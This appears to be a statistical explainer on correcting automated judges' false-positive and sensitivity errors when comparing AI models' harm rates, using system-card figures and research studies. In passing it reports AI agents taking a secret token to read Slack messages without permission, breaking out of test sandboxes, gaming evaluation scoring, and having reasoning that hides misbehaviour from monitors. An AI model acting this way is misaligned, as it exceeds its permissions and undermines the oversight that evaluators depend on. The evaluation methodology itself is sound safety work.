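In the example with 100,000 outputs per model, 900 of model A's 1,890 flags and 90 of model B's 1,089 are correct, so the judge's precision is 47.6% for A and 8.3% for B. Multiplying the observed ratio of flags, 1.74, by the ratio of precisions, 5.76, gives the ratio of correct flags, 10.

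Gao recommends that papers multiply the observed rate by the judge's precision and report the result beside the raw rate. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* applies a precision correction to its average rate. Multiplying by precision gives Se × π instead of π, so model A's rate would come out at 0.9% and model B's at 0.09%. Both are 10% below the true rates, but the ratio between them is correct.

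The correction fails if the evaluator uses the same precision for both models. Multiplying both observed rates by 0.835, the classifier's precision in Gao's sample, would leave the ratio at 1.74. Gao advises measuring precision on a labelled part of the same data, so comparing two models requires measuring it separately on each model's flags.

Reviewers don't have to read every flag. If they read 300 from each model, they will find about 143 harmful outputs from model A and 25 from model B, and the 95% interval for the ratio will run from roughly 6.7 to 15. If they read all 2,979 flags, the interval narrows to between 8 and 12. If they read all of model B's flags and 300 of model A's, 1,389 in total, the interval is almost as narrow, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of harmful outputs from model B.

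Reading the flags also removes this judge's ceiling of 1.89 on the ratio. If model B were a hundred times safer than model A, reviewers would find about nine real cases among model B's flags instead of 90. If they found none, the 95% upper limit on the number of real cases would be about three, so model A's rate would be at least 300 times as high, assuming equal sensitivity.

The reviewers also need to use the same definition of harm for both models. Schwinn and colleagues counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response helps to accomplish the harmful task. Its automated judge scores a response piece by piece and agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 400 examples. When they used it to regrade earlier jailbreak tests, one success rate fell from 93%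 to 69%. Flagging a vague response might be correct under the first definition and a false positive under the second. If one model's harmful responses tend to be vaguer than the other's, the choice of definition will change the ratio.

### Harm that the judge never flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can remove the false positives that shrink the ratio, but they can't find the harmful outputs that the judge missed. The corrected ratio is therefore right only if the judge misses the same share of both models' harmful outputs. If it caught 90% of model A's 1,000 harmful outputs but only 45% of model B's 100, reviewers would find 900 and 45, and the corrected ratio would be 20 instead of 10.

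Sensitivity can vary with features of the output that are unrelated to harm. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful outputs a judge missed could rise by as much as 0.24 after small changes, such as a different writing style. If sensitivity were 0.9 on model A and 0.66 on model B, the corrected ratio would be 13.6.

Checking a random sample of outputs for missed harm is slow when harm is rare. Reviewers would have to read almost 10,000 of model B's unflagged outputs to expect to find one harmful output. A second judge can flag some of the outputs that the first one missed, and reviewers can use a calibration set to estimate sensitivity.

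Biroli's audit suggests that reviewing only flagged responses could miss most of the harmful ones. Granite caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one of the two judges had flagged. But 3 of the 96 labelled responses that neither judge had flagged were also harmful. At that rate, the judges together would have missed about 119,000 harmful responses among the 3.8 million they didn't flag, compared with about 29,000 they caught. Granite's sensitivity would then be about 17%. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the share of unflagged responses that were harmful runs from 1% to 9%, and three labelling mistakes would be enough to explain the result.

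## Developers' safety reports with violation rates below one per cent

AI developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, when they release a model. Some of the harm rates in these reports are now below 0.1%, so even a judge with a very low false-positive rate can distort the ratio between two models' rates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the new model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks.

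OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 54,218 past tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models, Sol and Astra, produce a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tools. OpenAI's automated monitor then judged each model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at level 3 and Astra 34 times.

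Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, summarises its results in words. In tests with one request and one response, the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for an older model, gives rates with error bars in a table.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 |
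|---|---|---|
| What the rate measures | tasks with a level-3 flag | harmful responses to requests that violate policy |
| Rates | 0.135% for Sol, 0.063% for Astra | 1.55% in standard mode, 0.94% with extended thinking |
| Sample size | 54,218 tasks per model | table does not say |
| Error bars | none in the text | ±0.46 and ±0.36 percentage points |
| Who graded | OpenAI's automated monitor | table does not say |
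| Judge's error rates | OpenAI does not give them with these results | table does not say |
| Human review of flags | OpenAI does not mention any for these 107 flags | table does not say |

OpenAI's exact counts are unusually informative. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined nine earlier developer reports and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

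### Twenty flags against ten

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 outputs each from an older model and its successor. It flags 20 of the older model's outputs and 10 of the successor's, so the observed rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, and the observed ratio is 2.

With counts this small, chance alone makes the ratio very uncertain. The standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/20 + 1/10) = 0.39. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.76, and e^0.76 is about 2.14. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 2.14 gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 4.3, so the test doesn't rule out equal rates.

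Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The same method gives about 23,500 for a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, and 47,000 for a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. OpenAI's simulation was large enough for rates this low. If its two counts are independent, the 95% interval around the ratio of 2.1 is 1.4 to 3.2.

These intervals also assume that the outputs are independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the effective sample size. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective sample size is 29% of the actual number of prompts. The interval for the ratio of 20 flags to 10 would then run from about 0.5 to 8.

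Repeated runs of a few scenarios have the same problem. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes tests by the startup Gray Swan in which OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If Gray Swan ran every scenario equally often, GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached 0.8% by cheating on a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

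Chance variation is separate from the judge's mistakes. The next table shows how many of the 20 and 10 flags would be correct if the judge had the same false-positive rate f and the same sensitivity on both models.

| Assumed f | False flags per model | Correct flags, older model | Correct flags, newer model | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.08% | 8 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
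| 0.09% | 9 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | no finite value |

If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,250 (f = 0.08%), a true sixfold difference between the models can appear as a twofold one. Correcting for these false positives doesn't make the difference any more certain. The 95% interval for the true ratio still starts at about 0.9, and it has no upper limit because the newer model's ten flags could all be false.

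OpenAI's counts are similarly sensitive. If 20 of each model's flags were false (an f of about 0.04%), the true ratio would be 53 to 14, or 3.8. If 30 of each were false, it would be 43 to 4, or almost 11. The four Astra flags that OpenAI describes all look like real misbehaviour. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose them, but even if it had picked them at random, four correct flags out of four would be consistent with about half of Astra's flags being wrong.

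The low observed rates limit how high the monitor's false-positive rate can be. On Astra's outputs it can't be much above 0.063%, the rate of all flags, true and false. Most of the published jailbreak judges had false-positive rates well above that. But false positives could still account for all of Astra's flags, so if the monitor's error rates are the same on both models, the true ratio could be anything from 2.1 upwards.

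### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

If f is the same for both models, the true ratio of the older model's harm rate to the newer one's is at least 2, apart from chance. It can be lower if f differs. If the judge's false-positive rate is 0.18% on the older model and 0.08% on the newer one, it wrongly flags 18 and 8 outputs, respectively. That leaves two correct flags for each model, so they are equally safe. If the rates are 0.19% and 0.05%, there is one correct flag for the older model and five for the newer one, which makes the newer model five times as harmful.

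Such small differences in f hardly matter when harm is common. If the observed rates were 20% and 10% and the false-positive rates were 0.18% and 0.08%, the true ratio would still be almost exactly 2. But when the observed rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the models differ by only 0.1 percentage points, and the same difference in f can account for the whole gap.

A difference in writing style could produce a gap like this. Suppose the older model refuses 500 of the 10,000 requests with a long explanation of the danger, while the newer model refuses in one sentence. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the long refusals and none of the short ones, the older model gets ten extra flags. OpenAI corrects for response length in HealthBench, its test of health answers, because longer answers have more chances to meet the scoring criteria. OpenAI does not describe a similar correction in the Codex comparison.

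To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in f between 0.18% for one model and 0.08% for the other, people would need to label about 20,000 harmless outputs from each model, twice as many as the test contains. Reading the 30 flagged outputs would be far quicker.

OpenAI gave both models the same tasks, so the tasks can't explain the difference in flags. But the monitor may have made more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. If its false positive rate, f, were about 0.07 percentage points higher on Sol, or one extra false flag in every 1,400 harmless tasks, that alone would explain the 39-flag difference between the models.

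Unequal sensitivity is another possible explanation. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so a monitor that reads it may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. If the monitor made no false positives and caught 90% of Sol's level-3 actions but 42% of Astra's, the two models' true rates would be equal.

A drop that large seems unlikely for serious misbehaviour, because OpenAI's monitor for live traffic checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could detect many highly destructive actions without the reasoning. A smaller drop is plausible and would make Astra's improvement look larger than it is. False positives shared by both models would make the improvement look smaller.

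### Zero flags

If a judge flags a share p of outputs on average, the chance that it flags none of n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. If a judge flags none of 10,000 outputs, the expected observed rate is therefore below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Kaur gives limits of 0.57% for no harmful outputs in 520 and 0.14% for none in 2,100.

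The limit on the true harm rate is higher, because the judge misses some harm. The judge's correct flags make up a share Se·π of all outputs, and this share can't exceed 3/n, so

π ≤ 3 / (n·Se).

For 10,000 outputs, the limit is 0.033% if the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and 0.15% if it is 0.2. False positives don't weaken the limit, because they could only have added flags.

Neither Astra nor Sol had a level-4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks each, the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour is about one task in 18,000 if the monitor catches every case, and one in 3,600 if its sensitivity is 0.2. OpenAI has used synthetic cases to check that the monitor can detect this behaviour, but does not report its sensitivity with these results. Apart from those synthetic cases, every level-4 flag so far has been a false positive.

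A zero is harder to interpret without a sample size. In OpenAI's tests of agents in realistic workplaces, the rate of destructive actions was 2.9% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra when the models ran without instructions on when to ask for approval. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks. Assuming perfect detection, a zero in 500 tasks would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%, and a zero in 5,000 tasks with a true rate of up to 0.06%. OpenAI also reports a zero in a test of whether Astra attacks systems outside its assignment, but cautions that this does not show that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

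*Catching One in Five*, whose judge caught only about a fifth of known faults, also shows that a count of zero failures can be misleading. The study's agent takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated check found no failures, but people confirmed 23 separate defects.

For zero failures in 100 conversations, 3/n gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. Dividing by a sensitivity of 0.2 raises the limit to 15%. Two people independently read 80 of the project's conversations, and one found defects in 9 (11%) while the other found them in 15 (19%). The 3% limit was therefore much too low, and the 15% limit may also have been too low.

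The judge had flagged many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The check that decided whether a conversation had failed ignored these scores and notes. It reported a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. The check's sensitivity to most quality problems was zero by design, so a result of zero failures put no upper limit on how common those problems were.

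Rogan and Gladen's correction doesn't help either, because it subtracts the expected false positives from the observed rate, so an observed rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less. A developer could have found the fault by inserting conversations with known defects and seeing whether the check reported them. Kaur similarly recommends testing an evaluation on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

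### Has the model stopped improving?

Similar results across successive models can mean that the models have stopped getting safer, or that the test can no longer measure the improvement. Anthropic described Opus 5.5's results on its standard safeguards tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, which it had earlier described as comparable to Opus 4.8. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* calls Anthropic's harmful-request test saturated because Opus 4.5 gave a harmless response 99.78% of the time.

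That leaves an observed harm rate of 0.22%. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.2%, a later model that never produced a harmful response would still have an observed rate of 0.2%. In a test of 5,000 responses, the expected number of flagged responses would fall from 11 to 10, and no one could distinguish that drop from chance.

One way to tell a floor from a real plateau is to run the judge on responses that people have confirmed to be harmless. If it flags them about as often as it flags the new model's responses, the measured rate has reached the floor. People can also check whether the judge's flags on the last few models are correct, as most will be at a real plateau but not at the floor.

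A harder test can also help by raising the true harm rates well above the judge's false positive rate, f. With f = 0.1%, two models with true rates of 0.02% and 0.01% would have an observed ratio of 1.09. If harder prompts raised those rates to 20% and 10%, the observed ratio would be 1.99. Anthropic added experimental, higher-difficulty tests to its report on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI introduced its own set of difficult conversations because its earlier tests had become relatively saturated. But the judge may make more mistakes on harder material, so the developer would need to measure f again.

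A constant floor can't explain why some results get worse. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model's harmless response rate was 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's, so its harm rate was nearly three times as high. Either the model was less safe on these requests or the judge made more mistakes on its responses.

More recent results are harder to interpret. Anthropic tested whether its models would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the rates from more than 1,800 scenarios.

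| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The last two rates correspond to about 59 and 56 scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If f were 3%, the true rates would be about 0.3% for Opus 5.5 and 0.1% for Mythos 5.2, a threefold difference. Help Net Security does not say how Anthropic scored the test. A program can log whether a model used a particular credential or file, and if Anthropic scored the test that way, f was probably close to zero and the two models really did behave alike.

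Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, to express suspicion that it was being tested. The two are built on the same underlying model. Anthropic says this suspicion makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use. That difficulty would remain even if the judge made no errors.

### The case for automated grading

People could hardly have graded OpenAI's comparison by hand, since reading its 108,436 outputs at two minutes each would take about 3,600 hours. A person who read only 1,000 of Astra's outputs would more likely than not see none of the behaviour that the monitor flagged at level 3. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's live traffic that involves tools, which would be impractical for human reviewers.

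Developers supplement these judges with other evaluations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI combines scalable automated tests with deeper expert assessments, and that Google uses automated tests and human attackers. OpenAI presents its Codex results as an additional signal about the risk of using Astra internally and cautions against treating them as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

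The error bars in these reports cover sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. If Anthropic's ± marks a 95% interval and the responses are independent, its error bars for Opus 4.1 correspond to about 5,600 responses, half in each mode. The observed harm rate in standard mode was 1.65 times the rate with extended thinking. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless responses in both modes, the true ratio would be 2.4, but Anthropic would have printed the same error bars.

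## A study that measured its judge's errors and corrected its rates

An evaluator has to measure how often a judge makes mistakes before including them in an error bar. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* and published their rates before and after correcting for the judge's mistakes. They studied peer review, but the same arithmetic applies to harm rates.

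The researchers wanted to know whether AI reviewers criticise the same things in a scientific paper as human reviewers do. For each of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, they took up to three published human reviews and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each write another. They split the reviews into single criticisms and compared these in pairs, counting a pair as similar if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They counted 65,704 pairs (the rows of their results table add up to 64,626). That was far too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge.

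They checked the judge on 164 pairs with human labels.

| | Judge labels it similar | Judge labels it not similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar by the human standard | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Not similar by the human standard | 3 | 91 | 94 |

Here the judge labels pairs "similar" instead of "harmful", and the comparison is between types of pair instead of models. The judge's sensitivity is 61/70, or 87.1%, and its false-positive rate f is 3/94, or 3.2%.

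Three other language models matched GPT-5.4's overall accuracy of 152 correct labels out of 164. Accuracy alone is not enough to correct the rates, because a judge that makes 12 errors could have a false positive rate, f, anywhere from zero, if all 12 were missed pairs, to 12.8%, if all 12 were false positives.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction starts from the equation for the observed rate, p = f + (Se − f)·π, and solves it for the true rate. Subtracting f from both sides removes the false-positive floor:

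p − f = (Se − f)·π.

Dividing by Se − f then gives

π = (p − f) / (Se − f).

The judge labelled 6.0% of pairs from two different human reviewers as similar. Subtracting 3.19% leaves 2.81%, and dividing by 0.8395 gives 3.3%. Kim and colleagues report 3.4%, presumably because they started from an unrounded rate.

| Pairs from | Raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
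| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the lowest rate, for human–human pairs, and hardly changes the highest, for AI–AI pairs. This judge's false positives and missed pairs cancel out when the true rate is about 20%, and the AI–AI rate happens to be close to that. Among the human–human pairs, about half of the judge's roughly 1,200 "similar" labels would be wrong.

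The ratios therefore change much more than the AI–AI rate does. Correction raises the ratio of the AI–AI rate to the human–human rate from 3.5 to 6.1, and its ratio to the human–AI rate from 2.8 to 4.1. The ratio of the human–AI rate to the human–human rate rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

Kim and colleagues write that AI reviewers overlap with each other roughly six times as much as human reviewers do. They also say that using raw rates would leave their conclusions qualitatively unchanged. The order of the three rates would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from roughly six to three and a half.

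### Three errors in 94 pairs

The estimate of f is based on only three errors. The next table shows what the correction would have given if the judge had made a few more or fewer errors, with everything else the same.

| False positives in 94 pairs | f | Human–human rate | AI–AI rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.9% | 23.8% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 22.8% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 4.6% | 21.8% | 4.8 |
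| 3 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 2.1% | 19.8% | 9.4 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 0.8% | 18.8% | 23 |
| 6 | 6.4% | −0.5% | 17.7% | no meaningful value |

With two more errors, the difference would have been 23-fold instead of sixfold. Chance could easily have produced two more, because three errors in 94 give a 95% interval for f of about 0.7% to 9%. The corrected human–human rate would be 6.1% at f = 0.7% and negative at any f above 6%. The calibration set therefore shows that the human–human rate is low, but not whether it is 6% or practically zero.

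The calibration set also lacks the human–human pairs found in the data it corrects. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the judge's error rates apply to those pairs.

The calibration set's dissimilar pairs were probably also harder to judge than average. In 27 of the 94, both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper but made different complaints, and a judge is presumably most likely to mistake these for similar pairs. Such pairs make up 29% of the dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, but only about 9% of dissimilar human–human pairs and 26% of dissimilar AI–AI pairs. The published table of the judge's errors does not show whether its three false positives were among these 27 pairs. If all three were, f would be about 1.0% for human–human pairs and 2.8% for AI–AI pairs. The corrected rates would then be 5.8% and 21.2%, a ratio of 3.6, almost the same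 as the raw ratio.

Another headline figure may be even more sensitive to f. Kim and colleagues report that 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms have no human counterpart. The judge compares each AI criticism with every human one, and a single match counts as a counterpart, just as a single success counts in a jailbreak test with repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly matches 3.2% of dissimilar pairs and its errors are independent, a criticism with no real counterpart among 25 human ones has a 56% chance of at least one false match. The 26% is a corrected figure, but the correction formula in the paper's appendix is for single pairs. Using the same f for whole sets of comparisons would remove too few false matches.

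### Estimates below zero

A corrected rate is negative when the judge flags fewer outputs than f alone would predict. This usually happens by chance, because of random error in the estimate of f or in the observed rate, but f may also be lower on the test data than on the calibration set. If a model never produced harmful outputs, about half of its corrected rates would be negative even if the method were sound.

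Kim and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, and Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero. This makes sense for one rate, but truncated estimates are too high on average, because truncation raises the negative estimates to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a judge with f = 1% and a sensitivity of 0.9 labels 100,000 outputs from a harmless model, and the evaluator has estimated f from 10,000 harmless outputs. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.12 percentage points, and the truncated estimates would average about 0.05%. An evaluator who truncated the rate for each of 20 types of harm and then averaged them would report some harm from this harmless model.

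Truncating the safer model's estimated rate to zero also makes the ratio useless, because that rate is the denominator. The ratio becomes infinite even if the untruncated estimate was only slightly negative and the true rate could easily be 0.1%.

### Which measurement causes the uncertainty

A corrected rate depends on three measured quantities: the observed rate, f and the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give a formula for how much each contributes to its variance. If the judge labels n test outputs, and the calibration set has m₀ harmless outputs and m₁ harmful ones, the variance is approximately

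[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se − f)².

The first term is the sampling error in the observed rate, and it shrinks as the judge labels more outputs. The second term comes from uncertainty in f and the third from uncertainty in the sensitivity, and both shrink only when people label more calibration outputs. All three terms are larger when the judge is poor at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, because the denominator is smaller.

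When harm is rare, π² is tiny and the third term almost disappears. In the second term, (1 − π)² is close to one, so the uncertainty in f counts almost fully. Since p is then close to f, the second term is about n/m₀ times the first. If there are ten times as many test outputs as harmless calibration outputs, the second term is about ten times as large as the first.

The next table applies the formula to two types of pair in the peer-review study and to model B, the safer model in the earlier example. Model B has 100,000 test outputs, plus 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful calibration outputs.

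| | Human–human pairs | AI–AI pairs | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from the observed rate | 0.9% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Share from f | 98.5% | 65.7% | 90.1% |
| Share from sensitivity | 0.6% | 22.2% | 0.1% |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Corrected rate | 3.4% | 20.9% | 0.1% |

The standard error is the same for both types of pair, but it is a tenth of the AI–AI rate and well over half of the human–human rate. For model B, the standard error is larger than the rate. Having the judge label a million outputs instead of 100,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.118 to 0.112 points.

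The formula treats the pairs as independent, but criticisms of the same paper are related. Kim and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on resampled data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rates.

Their method would fail for a judge that made no false positives on the calibration set. Every round would then draw an f of exactly zero, so the interval would show no uncertainty about f. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct label and one error to each calibration count. But the added error has a large effect on very low rates. A judge with no false positives in 1,000 harmless outputs would get an adjusted f of about 0.1%, as high as model B's true harm rate.

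In the study's simulations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The simulations covered true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, using a judge with f = 30%, so the lowest rate above zero was 5%. The results are good evidence that the intervals work for ordinary accuracy scores, but weaker evidence that they work for harm rates of 0.1%.

Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a fixed number of human labels between harmless and harmful calibration outputs. For model B, their rule gives about 29 harmless outputs for every harmful one. The rule uses the observed rate in place of the true rate, which is reasonable when the judge is good and the outcome is common. Here the observed rate is 11 times too high, and minimising the variance directly gives about 330 to one. The difference hardly matters, since almost all the labels go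 to harmless outputs either way, and those are also easier to find.

### An interval for the ratio

Dividing one corrected rate by the other cancels Se − f, as long as it is the same for both models:

R = (p_A − f) / (p_B − f).

The sensitivity no longer appears, so an evaluator who only wants the ratio doesn't have to estimate it. But the same f is subtracted from both rates, and any error in f has a much greater proportional effect on the smaller rate.

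Computing a separate interval for each rate and then dividing the ends makes the ratio's lower limit too low. With 10,000 harmless calibration outputs and 100 harmful ones, model A's interval is about 0.75% to 1.25% and model B's is about −0.13% to 0.33%. Dividing A's lower limit by B's upper limit gives 2.3. But A's rate is at its lower limit mainly when the estimate of f is too high, while B's is at its upper limit mainly when the estimate is too low, and the same estimate can't be both. An interval calculated for the ratio itself, using the same f for both models, starts at 3.6.

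This interval has no upper limit because the data are compatible with an f of 1.089%, which would account for every flag on model B and leave a true rate of zero. In general, the ratio has no upper limit if the 95% interval for the safer model's corrected rate includes zero. The evaluator can still say that model A is at least 3.6 times as harmful, but "ten times" is only a point estimate. To get an upper limit in this example, people would need to label about 100,000 harmless calibration outputs, as many as there are outputs in model B's test.

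The ratio between the AI–AI and human–human rates has the same problem. If the judge's true f is 3.2%, about one calibration set in twelve would contain at least six false positives, enough to make the corrected human–human rate negative. Even if the two raw rates were exact, the uncertainty in f would allow any ratio above about 3.8.

The difference between the two rates is far more stable, because the subtracted f cancels, as it does with raw rates. Fiedler gives the corrected difference as (p_A − p_B) / (Se − f). As f rises from 0.7% to 9%, the difference between the AI–AI and human–human rates rises only from 17.0 to 18.8 percentage points.

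### How many labels a precise f requires

If people label m₀ harmless outputs, the standard error of f is √(f(1 − f)/m₀). Solving for m₀ gives the number of labels needed for a chosen standard error s:

m₀ = f(1 − f) / s².

A standard error of 0.02 percentage points is a modest target for a true rate of 0.1%, since it is a fifth of that rate.

| f | Harmless outputs to label | Expected false positives among them |
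|---|---|---|
| 1% | 247,500 | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 2,500 | 0.25 |

Producing 247,500 labels at two minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Even then, uncertainty in f would allow ratios from about 7 to 17 in the example with models A and B. Reading the judge's 2,979 flags on the two models would give a narrower interval with about an eightieth of the work.

The 2,500 in the last row is too optimistic, because normal approximations work badly with so few expected errors. With an f of 0.01%, there is a 78% chance that the judge wrongly flags none of the 2,500. The 95% upper limit on f would then be 3/2,500, or 0.12%, which is higher than this judge's observed rate for model B. With 30,000 labels and three false positives, the ratio could range from 9.3 to 12.4 given the uncertainty in f. A better judge therefore cuts the number of labels needed to about an eighth,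 not to the hundredth implied by the table.

Lee and colleagues derive when using human labels to count a model's harmful outputs directly gives a lower-variance estimate than using the same number of labels to calibrate a judge, even if the judge can label unlimited outputs. For a judge with f = 1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, calibration is better only if the true harm rate is above about 1.4%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, calibration needs about 13 times as many labels as direct counting to reach the same precision. If f is 0.01% at the same harm rate, calibration needs only about a quarter as many labels as direct counting.

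Seven language models were tested as judges of which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and none was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling. One of the cheaper judges was accurate enough on a different set of comparisons, AlpacaEval.

### Reusing one calibration set

An evaluator could reduce labelling by measuring f once and using it for many models. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Fiedler tested the correction when the error rates differ, using exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The human-checked answers for the correction all came from Qwen, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one.

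In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw labels from the better of the two judges put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's calibration set increased the error, putting Gemma 21.8 points behind with a 95% interval of 11.7 to 34.1, which excluded the true difference. Using a separate calibration set for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 35 ahead, too wide to be useful.

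The shared correction also gave a wrong result on mathematics, even though the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not differ significantly between the models. The models were actually 0.3 points apart, but the correction put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with an interval that again excluded the true gap. Failing to find a significant difference in the judge's error rates is therefore weak evidence that they are equal.

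Fiedler derives a formula for the resulting bias. If an evaluator corrects model B's rate with error rates measured on model A, the bias is, in the notation used here,

[ π_B·(Se_B − Se_A) + (1 − π_B)·(f_B − f_A) ] / (Se_A − f_A).

When harm is rare, the difference in f between the models changes the estimated rate far more than an equal difference in sensitivity, which is multiplied by π_B. Suppose f is 1% on model A and that value is used to correct both models' rates. If f is actually 1.1% on model B, model B's corrected rate is about 0.21% instead of 0.1%, and the true tenfold ratio becomes 4.7. If f is 0.95% on model B, the corrected rate is 0.044% and the ratio becomes 23. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 1.1%, people would have to label about 163,000 harmless outputs from each model.

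Fiedler recommends checking Se − f for each model and comparing the values. This check was informative for the exam answers but could miss the problem with rare harm. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and an f of 1% on one model, and 90.1% and 1.1% on the other, Se − f is 89% on both, but the shared correction would still double model B's rate.

### Estimators that use each model's own labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a rate without estimating f or sensitivity. People label a random sample of the model's outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on that sample. The evaluator then subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the full test to get the corrected estimate. If the judge flags 1.09% of the sample and people find 0.1% of it harmful, the difference is 0.99 percentage points.

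PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the sample and in the full test. The sample must therefore contain about the same share of harmful outputs as the full test, which rules out most purpose-built calibration sets. In the peer-review study's calibration set, the judge labelled 64 of 164 pairs as similar, but 70 were, so PPI would raise the human–human rate from 6.0% to 9.7%. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses each row of the table separately, so it does not matter that 43% of the calibration pairs were similar. In simulations by Lee and colleagues where the share of correct answers differed between the calibration and test sets, PPI was biased and the Rogan–Gladen correction was not.

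A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate h in the sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's rates on the full test and on the sample:

estimate = h + λ·(p_test − p_sample).

Setting λ to one gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to zero ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the value that minimises the variance.

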